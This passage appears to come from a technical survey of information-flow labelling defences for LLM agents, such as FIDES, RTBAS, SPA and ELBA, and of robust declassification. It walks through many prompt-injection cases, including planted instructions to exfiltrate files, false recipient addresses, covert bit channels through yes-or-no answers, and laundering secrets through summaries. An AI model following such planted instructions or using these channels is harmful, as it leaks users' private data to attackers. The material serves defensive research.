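Costa and colleagues call the integrity policy without the confidentiality policy "a form of *robust declassification*", because any breach of confidentiality then happens in a trusted context, so one can assume it was intentional. Kim and colleagues use the term for "either" policy. Four people worked on both papers, so the difference is probably a refinement rather than a disagreement.

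"Either" fits the definition more closely, because robust declassification does not restrict calls that release nothing secret. Requiring integrity alone is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The two differ in the (U,L) row, which matters a lot for any agent that uses the web.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with the user's own project. The agent searches the web, downloads some papers and opens a confidential design document. One of the papers contains instructions to install an attacker's package and run it on the design document, which would send the document to the attacker's server.

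The context becomes (U,L) when the agent reads the first search results. An integrity-only policy that covered web requests would block every download from then on. The "Either" policy allows the downloads because the agent has nothing secret to reveal. When the agent opens the design document, the context becomes (U,H), and both policies block the transfer to the attacker.

The stricter policy also protects against harms other than leaks. An attacker who controls an agent in a (U,L) context could make it post spam or overwrite files without leaking anything. This is why Costa and colleagues apply the integrity policy to consequential calls in general. FLOWSH can use a different policy for each kind of effect. In Kim and colleagues' examples, a web request needs "either", but a change to a protected file, such as a script that runs automatically, needs a trusted context.

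FLOWSH's settings express all this compactly. Each destination has a list of maximum labels, and a request passes if its label is no more restrictive than at least one of them. The four policies correspond to four lists:

- (T,H) gives integrity only.
- (U,L) gives confidentiality only.
- (U,L) and (T,H) together give "either".
- (T,L) gives "both".

The label (U,H) is more restrictive than every label on these lists, so it never passes. A destination can also have its own entry. If Alice runs a website, adding (U,{User,Alice}) for that site lets the agent send it anything Alice may already read, even if the context is untrusted.

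### What confidentiality alone leaves open

The confidentiality policy limits the damage from prompt injection by not allowing outside recipients to receive secrets. Costa and colleagues point out that it does not prevent prompt injection, because untrusted content can still influence the call.

In the earlier example of Alex's mailbox, Priya may see the sales figures but Marco may not. Planted text could make the agent send Priya a false request in Alex's name, perhaps with the real figures attached to make it convincing. It could also make the agent send a document to the entire company if the document's label listed all staff as readers. No unauthorised person would see anything in either case. Reader lists record who may see data, which is often a much larger group than the user would want to send it to.

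FIDES also leaves a gap in confidentiality itself. It checks the labels of a call's arguments, so it guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data into the call. An attacker who can see the sequence of calls might still learn something from the agent's choices.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a case in which every call passes such a check but the agent still leaks private information. A trusted plan queries a quarantined model, a second language model that reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The plan then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both digits are public constants, but planted text can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the digit sent reveals something about the notes.

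Myers and colleagues' rule for conventional programs would not allow this, because it also considers the label of whatever led the program to release the data. An agent needs the same precaution, because "either" allows any call that passes the confidentiality check and so otherwise has this gap too.

### The lethal trifecta

Developers also use rules of thumb that reach similar conclusions without labels. The best known, Willison's lethal trifecta (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025), consists of three capabilities that match the parts of the label rule. Private data makes a context secret, untrusted content makes it untrusted, and external communication supplies the outside recipient. An agent that lacks any one of the three cannot make the call that "either" blocks.

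The trifecta is coarser than a context label because it concerns what an agent can do, while the label records what the agent has read so far. An assistant with a mailbox and a web browser has all three capabilities as soon as the user sets it up. But if the user's first request is for a weather forecast, the agent can search the web from a (T,L) context without any risk to the mailbox. The trifecta also doesn't account for the recipient. A tool that can email strangers completes the trifecta even when the agent uses it only to answer Priya about Priya's own message.

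This coarseness is useful to people who connect tools from different sources to an agent they did not build. Willison observes that architectural defences don't help these people. They cannot add label checks, but they can notice when they are about to combine the three capabilities. He is also sceptical of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep rephrasing the instructions until one version works.

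Removing an agent's ability to send data to an attacker can be difficult. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could send web traffic only to listed domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. PromptArmor planted instructions that included the attacker's API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. Labels would not automatically solve this problem, because someone still has to decide who can read the data sent to each destination, and they could easily assume that only the user and Anthropic can read files uploaded through the API.

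### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

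Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an assistant that an attacker tries to control through a spam email, telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the bot read mail only from trustworthy senders, by giving it no private data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. In terms of labels, the first measure keeps the context trusted, the second keeps it public, and the third avoids unauthorised recipients. Apart from the human approval, these correspond to the ways a call can pass "either".

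Meta's rule applies to a whole session, whereas the label rule applies to each call. Meta does allow some switching, so an agent can browse the internet without private data and then move permanently to internal systems with external communication turned off. A context label would go from (U,L) to (U,H) at the same point, and the label check would then block the agent from sending data to outside recipients without the developer having to plan the switch.

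Meta describes the attack as a chain from A to B to C, but the agent can also access private data before it reads the untrusted input. In an example from Dongol, an agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email with planted instructions, and then requests a web address containing the number. The join of the labels is the same in either order. The Rule of Two also covers this case, since it depends only on how many of the properties are present.

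Meta's rule covers more than exfiltration because it includes changes of state. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because the trifecta doesn't cover other harms. He soon added a correction, noting that the rule treats A and C together as safe, even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm without any private data. This is the (U,L) row again, which the Rule of Two and "either" both allow and only a policy that includes integrity blocks. However, "either" is meant only to prevent leaks, so allowing this row is a defect only if a developer relies on "either" for more than that.

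### Models that behave randomly

The four-run test assumes that the secret and the attack determine what happens. But a model may produce different words from the same input, so a difference between two runs might not be caused by the secret. An agent might also ignore a malicious email in one run and obey it in the next. Willison gives this variation as a reason not to rely on instructions that tell the model to resist.

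A probabilistic definition would have to compare how likely the attacker is to see each outcome, which Kanniwadi and Myers left for future work. Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model in their proofs. Dongol lets the attacker choose which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys. Once these choices are fixed, the run is deterministic. The attacker could therefore have chosen anything a random model does, as long as the model's random choices do not depend on the secrets or on which calls the security check allows. This condition is substantial because a real model reads the secrets and the planted text together.

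The label rule is less sensitive to all this because it blocks a (U,H) call to an outside recipient no matter how the model came to request it. Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on this basis, letting the attacker dictate the model's entire output once the planted text had reached it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and checking its requests from outside. It adds that making a model deterministic would not be enough, because an attacker could still look for an input that produces a forbidden action.

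In a (T,H) context, the rule does rely on the model to release only what the user wanted, and a model can misunderstand a request even when no attacker is involved.

### Releases that nobody marked

In the programming language of Myers and colleagues, a programmer writes `declassify` wherever the program should release a secret. A model makes an ordinary call to send an email or fetch a web page, without marking it as a release. The application has to work out from the labels whether the call would release a secret, and infer from the trusted context whether somebody intended that. This inference is a weaker basis for allowing a release than a programmer's explicit decision.

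Some designs restore an explicit decision to declassify. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes declassifiers made of trusted code. A model may propose a value, but the declassifier must check it and issue a release for one particular destination field. Valid releases are narrow, such as a file path, a time interval or a value from a short fixed list. They can hide much less secret information than a paragraph of text, but this approach presumably wouldn't suit a task like the Project X summary.

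*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, allows a one-time release tied to a particular agent, destination and exact content. Another example from Dongol shows why the content matters. Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the next email whatever it contains. If the model obeys a planted instruction before the agent sends the reply, it can use up the approval by sending private data, and Alice's reply is never sent. This is a variant of the laundering attack on `declassify(z)` in which the attacker replaces z after its owner has agreed to the release. If Alice approves the exact text, the agent can send only that text.

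An exact release does not make the whole agent robust. *Agent libOS* does not require a trusted plan or claim to stop untrusted data from redirecting the agent.

### Releases that a stranger is supposed to trigger

Some tasks fail the four-run test even when the agent does exactly what the user wants. In Dongol's Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Suppose that she is free on either Monday or Tuesday, and that a stranger sends either a newsletter or a meeting request. The stranger receives:

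| Stranger's email | Free on Monday | Free on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| newsletter | nothing | nothing |
| meeting request | Monday | Tuesday |

This follows the same pattern as the salary theft. Dongol notes that robust declassification rejects this agent unless someone endorses the test for whether an email is a meeting request.

Dongol proposes relative security as an alternative, and calls robust declassification the closest classical notion to it. Relative security compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same security checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by planting text, some input to the reference agent would also reveal the difference. Meeting Reply passes with the planted instruction "send your calendar", because an honest meeting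 request would have revealed the same calendar. The agent fails if planted text makes it add a private reset code to its reply, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

This seems a better fit for an assistant that deals with strangers, but it can be too lenient. Dongol considers an agent whose plan is to tell a stranger whether a single guess at a secret is right. If planted text makes the agent send the entire secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Robust declassification rejects this agent, since one attack reveals much more than another. Dongol's framework also needs a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses every call as it goes.

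## Tracking labels and checking each outgoing call

To apply a label rule, an application needs the label of every call when the model requests it. FIDES, the agent design by Costa and colleagues, computes these labels inside the ordinary agent loop.

### The labelled loop

The basic version of FIDES adds labels to the loop as follows:

1. A tool returns its result with labels attached. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, so an email's date and body can have different labels.
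2. The application adds the result to the conversation and joins its label to the context label.
3. The application queries the model. The model's output gets the joined label of everything the model received.
4. If the model requests a tool call, the decision to make the call and each of its arguments inherit that label. The application checks them against a policy and runs the tool only if they pass.
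5. The tool's new result gets the joined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool writes to storage gets this label too.

In the third step, FIDES cautiously assumes that every part of the conversation affected the model's output, because any part might have.

The last step stops an agent from removing a label from data by storing the data and reading it back. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with one tool that can send private messages and another that lists sent messages and labels them public. The agent could send a secret to the user's own account and then read it back as public data. Keeping the label on the stored message prevents this.

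### What one untrusted email does

Suppose the mailbox in the Project X example contains nineteen private messages from trusted colleagues and one email from a stranger. That one email makes the context (U,H), so the "either" rule blocks both the theft and the summary for the manager.

The restriction lasts for the rest of the task, because a join can never relax a label and the basic loop removes nothing from the conversation. If the user next asks the agent to send a tax return to an accountant, the application blocks that too, even if the stranger's email was a harmless newsletter. The application would have allowed the same request in a new conversation. Zhong and colleagues call this problem label creep.

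An unnecessary call can have the same effect. In one task that Costa and colleagues examined, the user had already named the Slack channel to use, but the model requested a list of all channels anyway. The channel names counted as untrusted, so the context became untrusted too.

### Hiding untrusted results in variables

The full version of FIDES tries to keep untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the context label. The main model sees any part that would leave the context label unchanged. FIDES stores the other parts in variables and shows the model only the variable names, such as `#read_emails_0.subject`.

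The model can use these names as arguments. Just before the call, FIDES replaces each name with the stored content, which still has its original label. The parts of a call can therefore have different labels. For example, the model might choose the tool and recipient in a trusted context while the message body is untrusted.

This is enough for the first of three email tasks that Costa and colleagues use as examples. The user asks the agent to send someone the top three emails in a Slack message. An ordinary agent reads the emails, so its context is untrusted when it writes the message. With FIDES, the main model requests the emails, receives a variable name, and passes the name to the messaging tool. Any planted text ends up in the Slack message, but the main model never reads it.

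Other designs use similar placeholders. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) replace untrusted data with an identifier and give the data to a separate agent with restricted privileges. FIDES hides only what would change the context label, so the main model can still read trusted results directly.

The model can sometimes complete a task without reading the hidden text. In another example from Costa and colleagues, the user wants to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and the text of the messages. The model still gets a list of variables for each channel, so it can find the shortest list and pass that channel's hidden name to the tool that adds people.

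This example also shows a weakness in the labels. Anyone who can post messages can change how many there are, and so might influence where Alice ends up. The context still counts as trusted because the labels cover the contents of the messages but not the length of the list.

### Asking a quarantined model

The second email task is to summarise the top three emails and send the summary over Slack. Summarising the emails requires reading them, so FIDES gives them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, and the main model passes it on without reading it.

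The summary gets the joined label of the context and every variable the quarantined model read, so a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted and a summary of a secret is still secret.

The same method works for Project X. The main model requests the mailbox, has the quarantined model write the summary, and then requests an email to the manager with the summary as its body. The planted instruction to send mail to the attacker reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The attacker can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it blank.

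In the third task, the agent has to create a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting. The main model can't plan this without learning whether there is a request. It could use FIDES's inspection tool to put the emails into the conversation, but this would expose it to any planted instructions and make the context untrusted.

FIDES therefore lets the main model restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. The agent makes five calls:

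1. Read the emails and store them in a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, allowing only yes or no.
3. Inspect that answer.
4. If it is yes, ask the quarantined model for the details of the event and store them in another variable.
5. Create the event, using the stored details.

The restriction relies on constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing text outside a given format. A planted email can still change the answer from no to yes, but a yes cannot give the main model a new instruction.

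FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label. A Boolean (yes or no) ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject an untrusted paragraph. This is a limited form of endorsement, since the agent acts on an answer that a stranger may have influenced. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their benchmark experiments because most tasks did not need it, so their results do not show how well it works in practice.

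### How much a short answer can carry

An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂(n) bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit. Asking more questions raises the limit, because k answers with n possible values each can form nᵏ different sequences and so carry up to k × log₂(n) bits.

| Answers the main model inspects | Possible sequences | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| one yes or no | 2 | 1 |
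| one choice among three actions | 3 | 1.6 |
| ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| eight choices among 26 letters | about 209 billion | 37.6 |

The last row is enough to spell out any eight-letter name. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude used this kind of channel.

The same limit applies to secrets. If a yes-or-no answer depends on a private message and affects a call that an attacker can see, it reveals at most one bit about the message.

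The types in FIDES's labels do not show how many questions have been asked. The join of two Booleans is still a Boolean, so the type is the same after one question as after a thousand. A policy that accepts untrusted Booleans would therefore need a separate limit on how many the main model may inspect.

A few bits can also do a lot of harm. In one sample run from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model reads the reviews, and the main model inspects a single Boolean. Someone who can post reviews may be able to change that Boolean, which is enough to cause or prevent the booking.

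### A trusted call with an untrusted body

Suppose FIDES is about to send the Project X summary to the manager, who was not copied on the emails. The main model chose the tool and the recipient in a trusted context. But the body is labeled (U,H), because the quarantined model wrote it from private messages and a stranger's email.

The 2006 typing rule of Myers and colleagues would reject this release because the data is untrusted. To see why this matters, suppose the mailbox also contains a salary offer and the main model passes the whole mailbox to the quarantined model. The stranger's email is either harmless or tells the quarantined model to include the offer in the summary. If the quarantined model obeys, somebody who can read the manager's mail sees this:

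| Stranger's email | Offer is $50,000 | Offer is $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | "on schedule" | "on schedule" |
| malicious | "on schedule, $50,000" | "on schedule, $90,000" |

The malicious email makes the two offers distinguishable, so the agent violates robust declassification. The attacker chose what the agent's email contained, but did not choose its recipient or cause the agent to send it. Zdancewic's 2003 type system missed the same kind of laundering.

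The later version by Chong and Myers is more lenient here, because it considers only the influence of people who gain access to the data. If only the manager gains access and had no part in the stranger's email, the release passes. If the agent sends the summary to the stranger, or if the manager and the stranger are working together and the labels reflect this, the release fails. A release that passes might still give the manager a salary offer that the user never meant to share.

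The agent can reduce the damage by giving the quarantined model less to read. If the main model first used a trusted search for "Project X" and passed on only the results, planted text in one of them could not bring a salary offer from an unrelated email into the summary, but it could still change which project details appear there.

### The policies FIDES actually uses

Unlike the integrity policy that Costa and colleagues define in the main part of their paper, the policies in their experiments ignore whether a call's arguments are trusted:

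| Policy | A call passes if | Examples of tools |
|---|---|---|
| integrity | the decision is trusted | sending money, sharing a file |
| permissive | it passes the confidentiality check or the decision is trusted | sending email or Slack messages |
| restrictive | it passes the confidentiality check and the decision is trusted | adding people to a calendar event |

In these experiments, a message with an untrusted link fails the confidentiality check even if every recipient is an authorised reader, because a link can carry private data out in a web request.

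Costa and colleagues describe the permissive policy as robust declassification. The policy resembles the "either" rule but is weaker because it considers only the integrity of the decision. It allows the agent to send the Project X summary to the manager even if planted text has added secrets to it.

The recipient is also an argument, which creates a more serious problem. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a tax return to an accountant whose address is somewhere in the mailbox. The main model gets the address from the quarantined model and passes it to the email tool without reading it. A stranger could email the user, posing as the accountant, and give a new address. The confidentiality check fails, because the stranger is not an authorised reader of the tax return. But the main model decided to send the email in a trusted context, so the permissive policy lets the call through and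 the stranger gets the tax return.

Costa and colleagues mention that a policy could require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message. Such a policy would block the false address, but it would not stop an attacker from laundering secrets through the message body.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, stress that an attack of this type doesn't need a planted instruction. The agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person because an invoice contained the attacker's bank account. FIDES stopped every attack in its benchmark that broke its policies, but those attacks told the agent to make particular tool calls, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who only supplies a false address.

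FIDES's default checks cover tool calls but not the agent's final reply, which Costa and colleagues treat as having no outside effects. In the Superhuman and EchoLeak attacks, however, data leaked when the user's application loaded an image from the reply. An application that loads images automatically would need to check replies too, which FIDES can do with a small change to the loop.

### Removing what the model doesn't need

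Zhong and colleagues' RTBAS lets the model read untrusted text but tries not to label every output as though it depended on all of that text. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant. RTBAS joins their labels and removes every part of the conversation whose label is more restrictive than the joined label or not comparable with it. The model works from what remains. If its next call would break the policy, RTBAS asks the user for approval.

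For Project X, the screener might mark only the colleagues' messages as relevant. Their joined label is (T,H), so RTBAS removes the stranger's (U,H) email before the model writes the summary. The model then writes to the manager from a trusted context. But if the stranger's email is about Project X and is needed for the summary, the label becomes (U,H) and the user has to decide.

One version of the screener is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. The other uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affected the output. An open model calculates the scores, and a small neural network uses them to predict which parts mattered. The network was right 81% of the time on test data.

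Attention scores are an imperfect measure of which data a tool call depends on. Zhong and colleagues examined the scores for data that tool calls did and did not depend on. For agents running on GPT-4o, 14% of the scores for relevant data fell below 0.2 on a scale up to 1, compared with 44% for agents running on Claude.

Zhong and colleagues say that mistakes by the screener cannot compromise security. If the screener overlooks an important email, the model may do the task badly, but it cannot copy from an email that RTBAS has removed. If the screener includes too much, the user gets unnecessary requests for approval.

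This argument works for text that the model reads directly, but the screener's choice can also carry information, because the screener reads both the planted text and the secrets before determining what the model sees next. With the four combined labels, it can choose among at most four versions of the conversation, so each choice carries up to two bits. An attacker who can fool the screener might use this to influence an output that RTBAS labels as trusted.

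An earlier method by Siddiqui and colleagues looks for a smaller set of inputs that produces a similar answer. It then generates the answer again from those inputs alone, so the answer needs only their joined label. Zhong and colleagues explain that the simplest version has to try every subset of the inputs. A faster version tries combinations of labels, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional level, so it needs 16 extra model calls with four levels and 64 with six. The method labels only the model's response and has no rules for tool calls or user approval.

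### Measuring influence by degrees

Joining labels treats a sentence that barely affects an answer the same as one that determines it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) try to measure the difference in *GIF*. In their example, a company's agent screens job applicants against fixed criteria, but one CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. When the agent obeys, GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the planted instruction, 27 to the company's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

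A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers. GIF makes small random changes to the numbers for one passage and estimates how much they reveal themselves in the model's next output:

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the size of the random changes and I is the identity matrix. The matrix M describes how strongly a change in each direction affects the probabilities of the possible outputs, and its eigenvalues λᵢ give the strength of the effect in separate directions. If no change to the passage affects the output, every λᵢ is zero and so is the score.

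Štorek and colleagues prove that the true flow of information is at most this score plus an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. They checked the proof by computer. The guarantee covers only very small changes around one particular prompt, so it doesn't limit what an attacker could achieve with different text, for example by replacing an entire email. The score also depends on τ, so GIF's 82 bits are not directly comparable with the one-bit limit on a yes or no.

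GIF seems better than attention at finding the passages that matter. Štorek and colleagues compared it with their own implementation of the attention method from RTBAS, using six models. They tested how well each method's 50 highest-ranked pieces of text separated runs that broke the policy from runs that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, GIF scored 0.91 for prompt injection and 0.75 for privacy leaks in two of the benchmarks, while attention scored 0.84 and 0.57.

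For the test, the researchers had specified in advance which text was malicious or private. In a more practical version, GIF selects the most influential passages and a language model uses them to decide whether to allow the call. This can reduce the computation the model needs and make it more accurate, but the final decision no longer comes from a fixed rule, so an attacker could try to persuade the model to allow the call.

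The measure can also reveal attacks that a benchmark misses. In one run, planted text told the agent to send the contents of a private email to the attacker. The agent sent details of a calendar event to the attacker's address instead. The benchmark counted this as a failed attack, but GIF attributed 31% of the information in the address to the planted text.

### Separate contexts and stored results

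Another way to limit label creep is to give risky work its own context. ELBA, the system presented in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), lets an agent start a sub-agent whose context label rises separately. The sub-agent returns its result sealed, with a label attached. The main agent can pass the sealed result to a tool without raising its own label, but opening the result raises it.

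FIDES's quarantined model works similarly but can't use tools, whereas an ELBA sub-agent can read an untrusted page and then keep searching, as long as each call passes the label checks. Zhou and colleagues tested this by making the sub-agents treat planted text as their instructions. With the checks on, all 735 attacks failed for each of four models. Without them, up to 42% succeeded, depending on the model.

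The problem lasts longer in agents that remember earlier conversations. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details, then asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice. If the invoice goes back into the conversation, any planted instructions return with it. If the agent stores the invoice without its label, the attacker's bank account may now look trusted.

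Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores each result with its label and a short description. On Tuesday, the model that plans the payment receives the description but not the invoice. SPA retrieves the invoice and restores its original label only when it carries out the plan. The new request can therefore start in a trusted context while the old data stays untrusted.

Unlike FIDES, SPA also has the planning model write a complete plan, and checks all of it before any tool runs. Each step gets the joined label of its inputs and of any condition that determines whether the step runs. In the plan "if the email contains a meeting request, create an event", the event depends on an untrusted email even when all its details are trusted. SPA would reject this plan if the calendar tool required trusted input, whereas FIDES could allow it by making an exception for a Boolean.

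SPA also rejects a plan if even one argument is untrusted. If the email tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the Project X summary, as the 2006 rule does. This prevents laundering but blocks many ordinary tasks in which an agent has to act on outside information.

SPA can be stricter or looser than robust declassification, depending on how its limits are set. Each tool has one limit on how secret its input can be and another on how untrusted it can be, and a call must meet both. SPA therefore cannot express the "either" rule, which needs two alternative limits, (U,L) for untrusted public data and (T,H) for trusted secrets. If the email tool accepts only public data, SPA blocks the tax return even when nobody untrusted has influenced the request. If the deployer sets the limits to allow both trusted secrets and untrusted public data, the tool will also accept untrusted secrets.

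### The guarantee FIDES gives

FIDES's formal guarantee for confidentiality is explicit secrecy. To apply this property, one takes a run of the agent and records the tool calls and their effects as a function g on the stored data. One then applies the same g to two sets of data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires:

d₁ =_L d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

The symbol =_L means that the public parts are identical. If the recorded calls copy a salary into a public file, g produces different public results for different salaries, so the agent fails.

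Explicit secrecy keeps the sequence of calls fixed even if a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls. Suppose an agent visits one web page if a salary is above $70,000 and another if it is not. Neither request contains the salary, and each recorded sequence has the same public effect whatever the salary is, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who can see which page it visited learns whether the salary is above $70,000. Costa and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

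If planted text made the agent choose its page in this way, the agent would violate robust declassification while satisfying explicit secrecy. Sending the tax return in an entirely trusted context violates explicit secrecy because it copies a secret to an outside recipient. That release is still robust because no attacker influenced it, so neither property implies the other.

In the FIDES experiments, explicit secrecy fits the confidentiality policy, which never lets a secret go to an outside recipient. The permissive policy allows more than explicit secrecy does, because it makes exceptions for trusted decisions.

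FIDES could close part of the gap because it labels the decision to make a call separately from the call's arguments. If the decision is labeled (U,H), a stricter policy could block any call that an outsider would see, even if every argument is public. SPA applies this kind of check to the conditions in its plans. In FIDES, the check would prevent the agent from making even a harmless web search without approval once both secret and untrusted text had entered the main model's context.

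## When untrusted text is allowed to influence a release

Suppose a stranger emails Alex to ask for a price list. Alex's company has one for schools and one for hospitals. Neither is public, but Alex is happy for the agent to send either list to anyone who asks. The agent has to read the email to find out which list the stranger wants, so untrusted text determines what it releases. Like the Meeting Reply agent that Dongol describes, this agent fails the four-run test even though it does what its user wants.

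Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that strict isolation would rule out most realistic tasks, because the value an action needs often appears only in text that a stranger could have written. In their example, a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name termcolor in a forum post.

### Endorsing a buyer's choice

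Myers and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2006. They considered a business that sells secret information and doesn't mind which item a customer picks, as long as the customer pays:

```
[•]
if x = 1 then z := declassify(y1) else z := declassify(y2)
```

The items y1 and y2 are trusted and secret (T,H), and the choice x is untrusted and public (U,L). The customer's code goes in the hole and sets x. The program isn't robust, because the customer's code can change which secret is released.

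Their solution is an operation called `endorse`, which returns a value unchanged but marks it as trusted. By using it, the programmer states that an untrusted person may affect this value and that the security policy doesn't depend on the value. Here the programmer would add the line `x' := endorse(x)` and test `x'` instead of `x`.

Myers and colleagues then weaken the requirement to what they call qualified robustness. For the purposes of the test, endorse returns an arbitrary value instead of the one the attacker supplied:

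⟨M, endorse(e, ℓ)⟩ ⟶ val, for any value val

Here M is the memory, e is the untrusted expression and ℓ is its new label. Each run now has a set of possible outcomes, and two runs look alike if every outcome of one has a matching outcome in the other. The rest of the definition is the same as before, except for some details about runs that never finish.

Suppose that y1 is either 5 or 9 and that y2 is 7. The possible final values of z are:

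| Program and choice | y1 = 5 | y1 = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| no endorsement, x = 1 | 5 | 9 |
| no endorsement, x = 2 | 7 | 7 |
| endorsement, x = 1 | 5 or 7 | 9 or 7 |
| endorsement, x = 2 | 5 or 7 | 9 or 7 |

Without the endorsement, only one of the two choices lets the customer tell the values of y1 apart. With it, the two choices give identical rows, so the program passes. Alex could endorse the stranger's choice of price list in the same way.

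Another of their examples is the game Battleship, in which each player hides ships on a grid and the opponent names a square to find out whether a ship is there. The program endorses the opponent's choice of square. The opponent may pick any square, but must not be able to make the program reveal more than one square per turn.

Endorsement would be worthless if the attacker could decide when it happens. Myers and colleagues illustrate this with a program that amounts to the following:

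```
[•]
if x then y := endorse(u)
if y then v := declassify(w)
```

The attacker controls x and u, y starts as false, and w is secret. If x is false, the program releases nothing. If the attacker sets x to true, the program endorses u and can then release w. The program fails the definition, and the typing rules reject it because a trusted variable cannot receive an endorsed value in a branch that depends on untrusted data. The rules also ban `endorse` from the attacker's code.

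In an agent, the equivalent of x would be a sentence in the stranger's email claiming that Alex has approved the request. The email can name a price list, but only Alex or trusted code can decide to let strangers choose one.

### What the arbitrary value hides

Myers and colleagues admit that their definition accepts some insecure programs. One of them is, in essence:

```
[•]
y := y mod 2
x := endorse(y)
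if x > 42 then v := declassify(w)
if u then v := declassify(w)
```

The first release can never happen, because x is always 0 or 1. But the definition allows x to be any value, including 50, so w counts as a secret that the program might release whatever the attacker does. This hides the attacker's control over the second release through u. The typing rules still reject the program, because u is untrusted.

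Another weakness is that an arbitrary value does not depend on whatever influenced the original, so the definition does not account for endorsed data that depended on a secret. Myers and colleagues give a program in which the attacker picks which of two endorsed secrets to release. The program satisfies the definition, and only the typing rules reject it.

Cecchetti and colleagues showed in 2017 that the typing rules weren't enough either, because they placed no limit on how secret the endorsed data could be. Three insecure programs exploit this.

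### A password checker that accepts its own password

The first is another password checker:

```
check_password(guess):
    g := endorse(guess)
    result := (g == password)
    return declassify(result)
```

The password is labelled (T,H). The guess comes from a stranger, and the programmer labelled it (U,H), perhaps because guesses seem as sensitive as passwords. The checker has to endorse the guess before using it; otherwise, untrusted data would influence the declassification.

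Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can now call the checker with the password itself as the guess. This is legal because data can always move from (T,H) to the more restrictive label (U,H). The guess is then correct, so an attacker can log in without knowing the password or learning anything about it. This differs from the earlier laundering attack on a password checker, in which the attacker learned a secret.

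Cecchetti and colleagues blame the endorsement, which treats sensitive information as though the attacker had made it up. They fix this by giving the guess a label that lets the guesser read it. Copying the password into the guess would then reveal the password to the guesser, which ordinary information-flow rules forbid.

### Bidding one more than a hidden bid

The second program is a sealed-bid auction with two bidders and an auctioneer they both trust:

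1. Alice sends her bid to the auctioneer. Its label says that nobody can read it until both Alice and Bob agree to release it.
2. The auctioneer endorses the bid, so that Alice can't change it on her own, and broadcasts it to both of them, still sealed.
3. Bob sends a bid with the same secrecy.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and broadcasts it.
5. The auctioneer declassifies both bids.

Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but he can still compute with it. In the third step he can set his bid to Alice's bid plus one. The result is as secret as her bid, which fits the protocol, and he always wins by the smallest possible margin. Both bids are trusted when the auctioneer declassifies them, so the older rules for robust declassification allow this.

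Malleable encryption has a similar problem. It lets someone turn an encrypted message into an encryption of a related message without being able to read either, and a bidder could exploit this in the same way.

Here too, less restrictive labels make the bids safer. If only Alice must agree to release her bid and only Bob must agree to release his, the information flow rules don't allow a value computed from Alice's bid to go into Bob's.

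### Endorsing only what the supplier could read

Cecchetti and colleagues call an endorsement transparent if the people who supplied the data could have read it. Bob's bid fails this condition because it contains information about Alice's bid that Bob couldn't see.

The formal definition again compares four runs. Suppose Alice bids either 100 or 200. The table compares two attacks by Bob and gives the auctioneer's trusted record of his bid:

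| Bob's attack | Alice bids 100 | Alice bids 200 |
|---|---|---|
| bid 101 | 101 | 101 |
| bid Alice's bid plus one | 101 | 201 |

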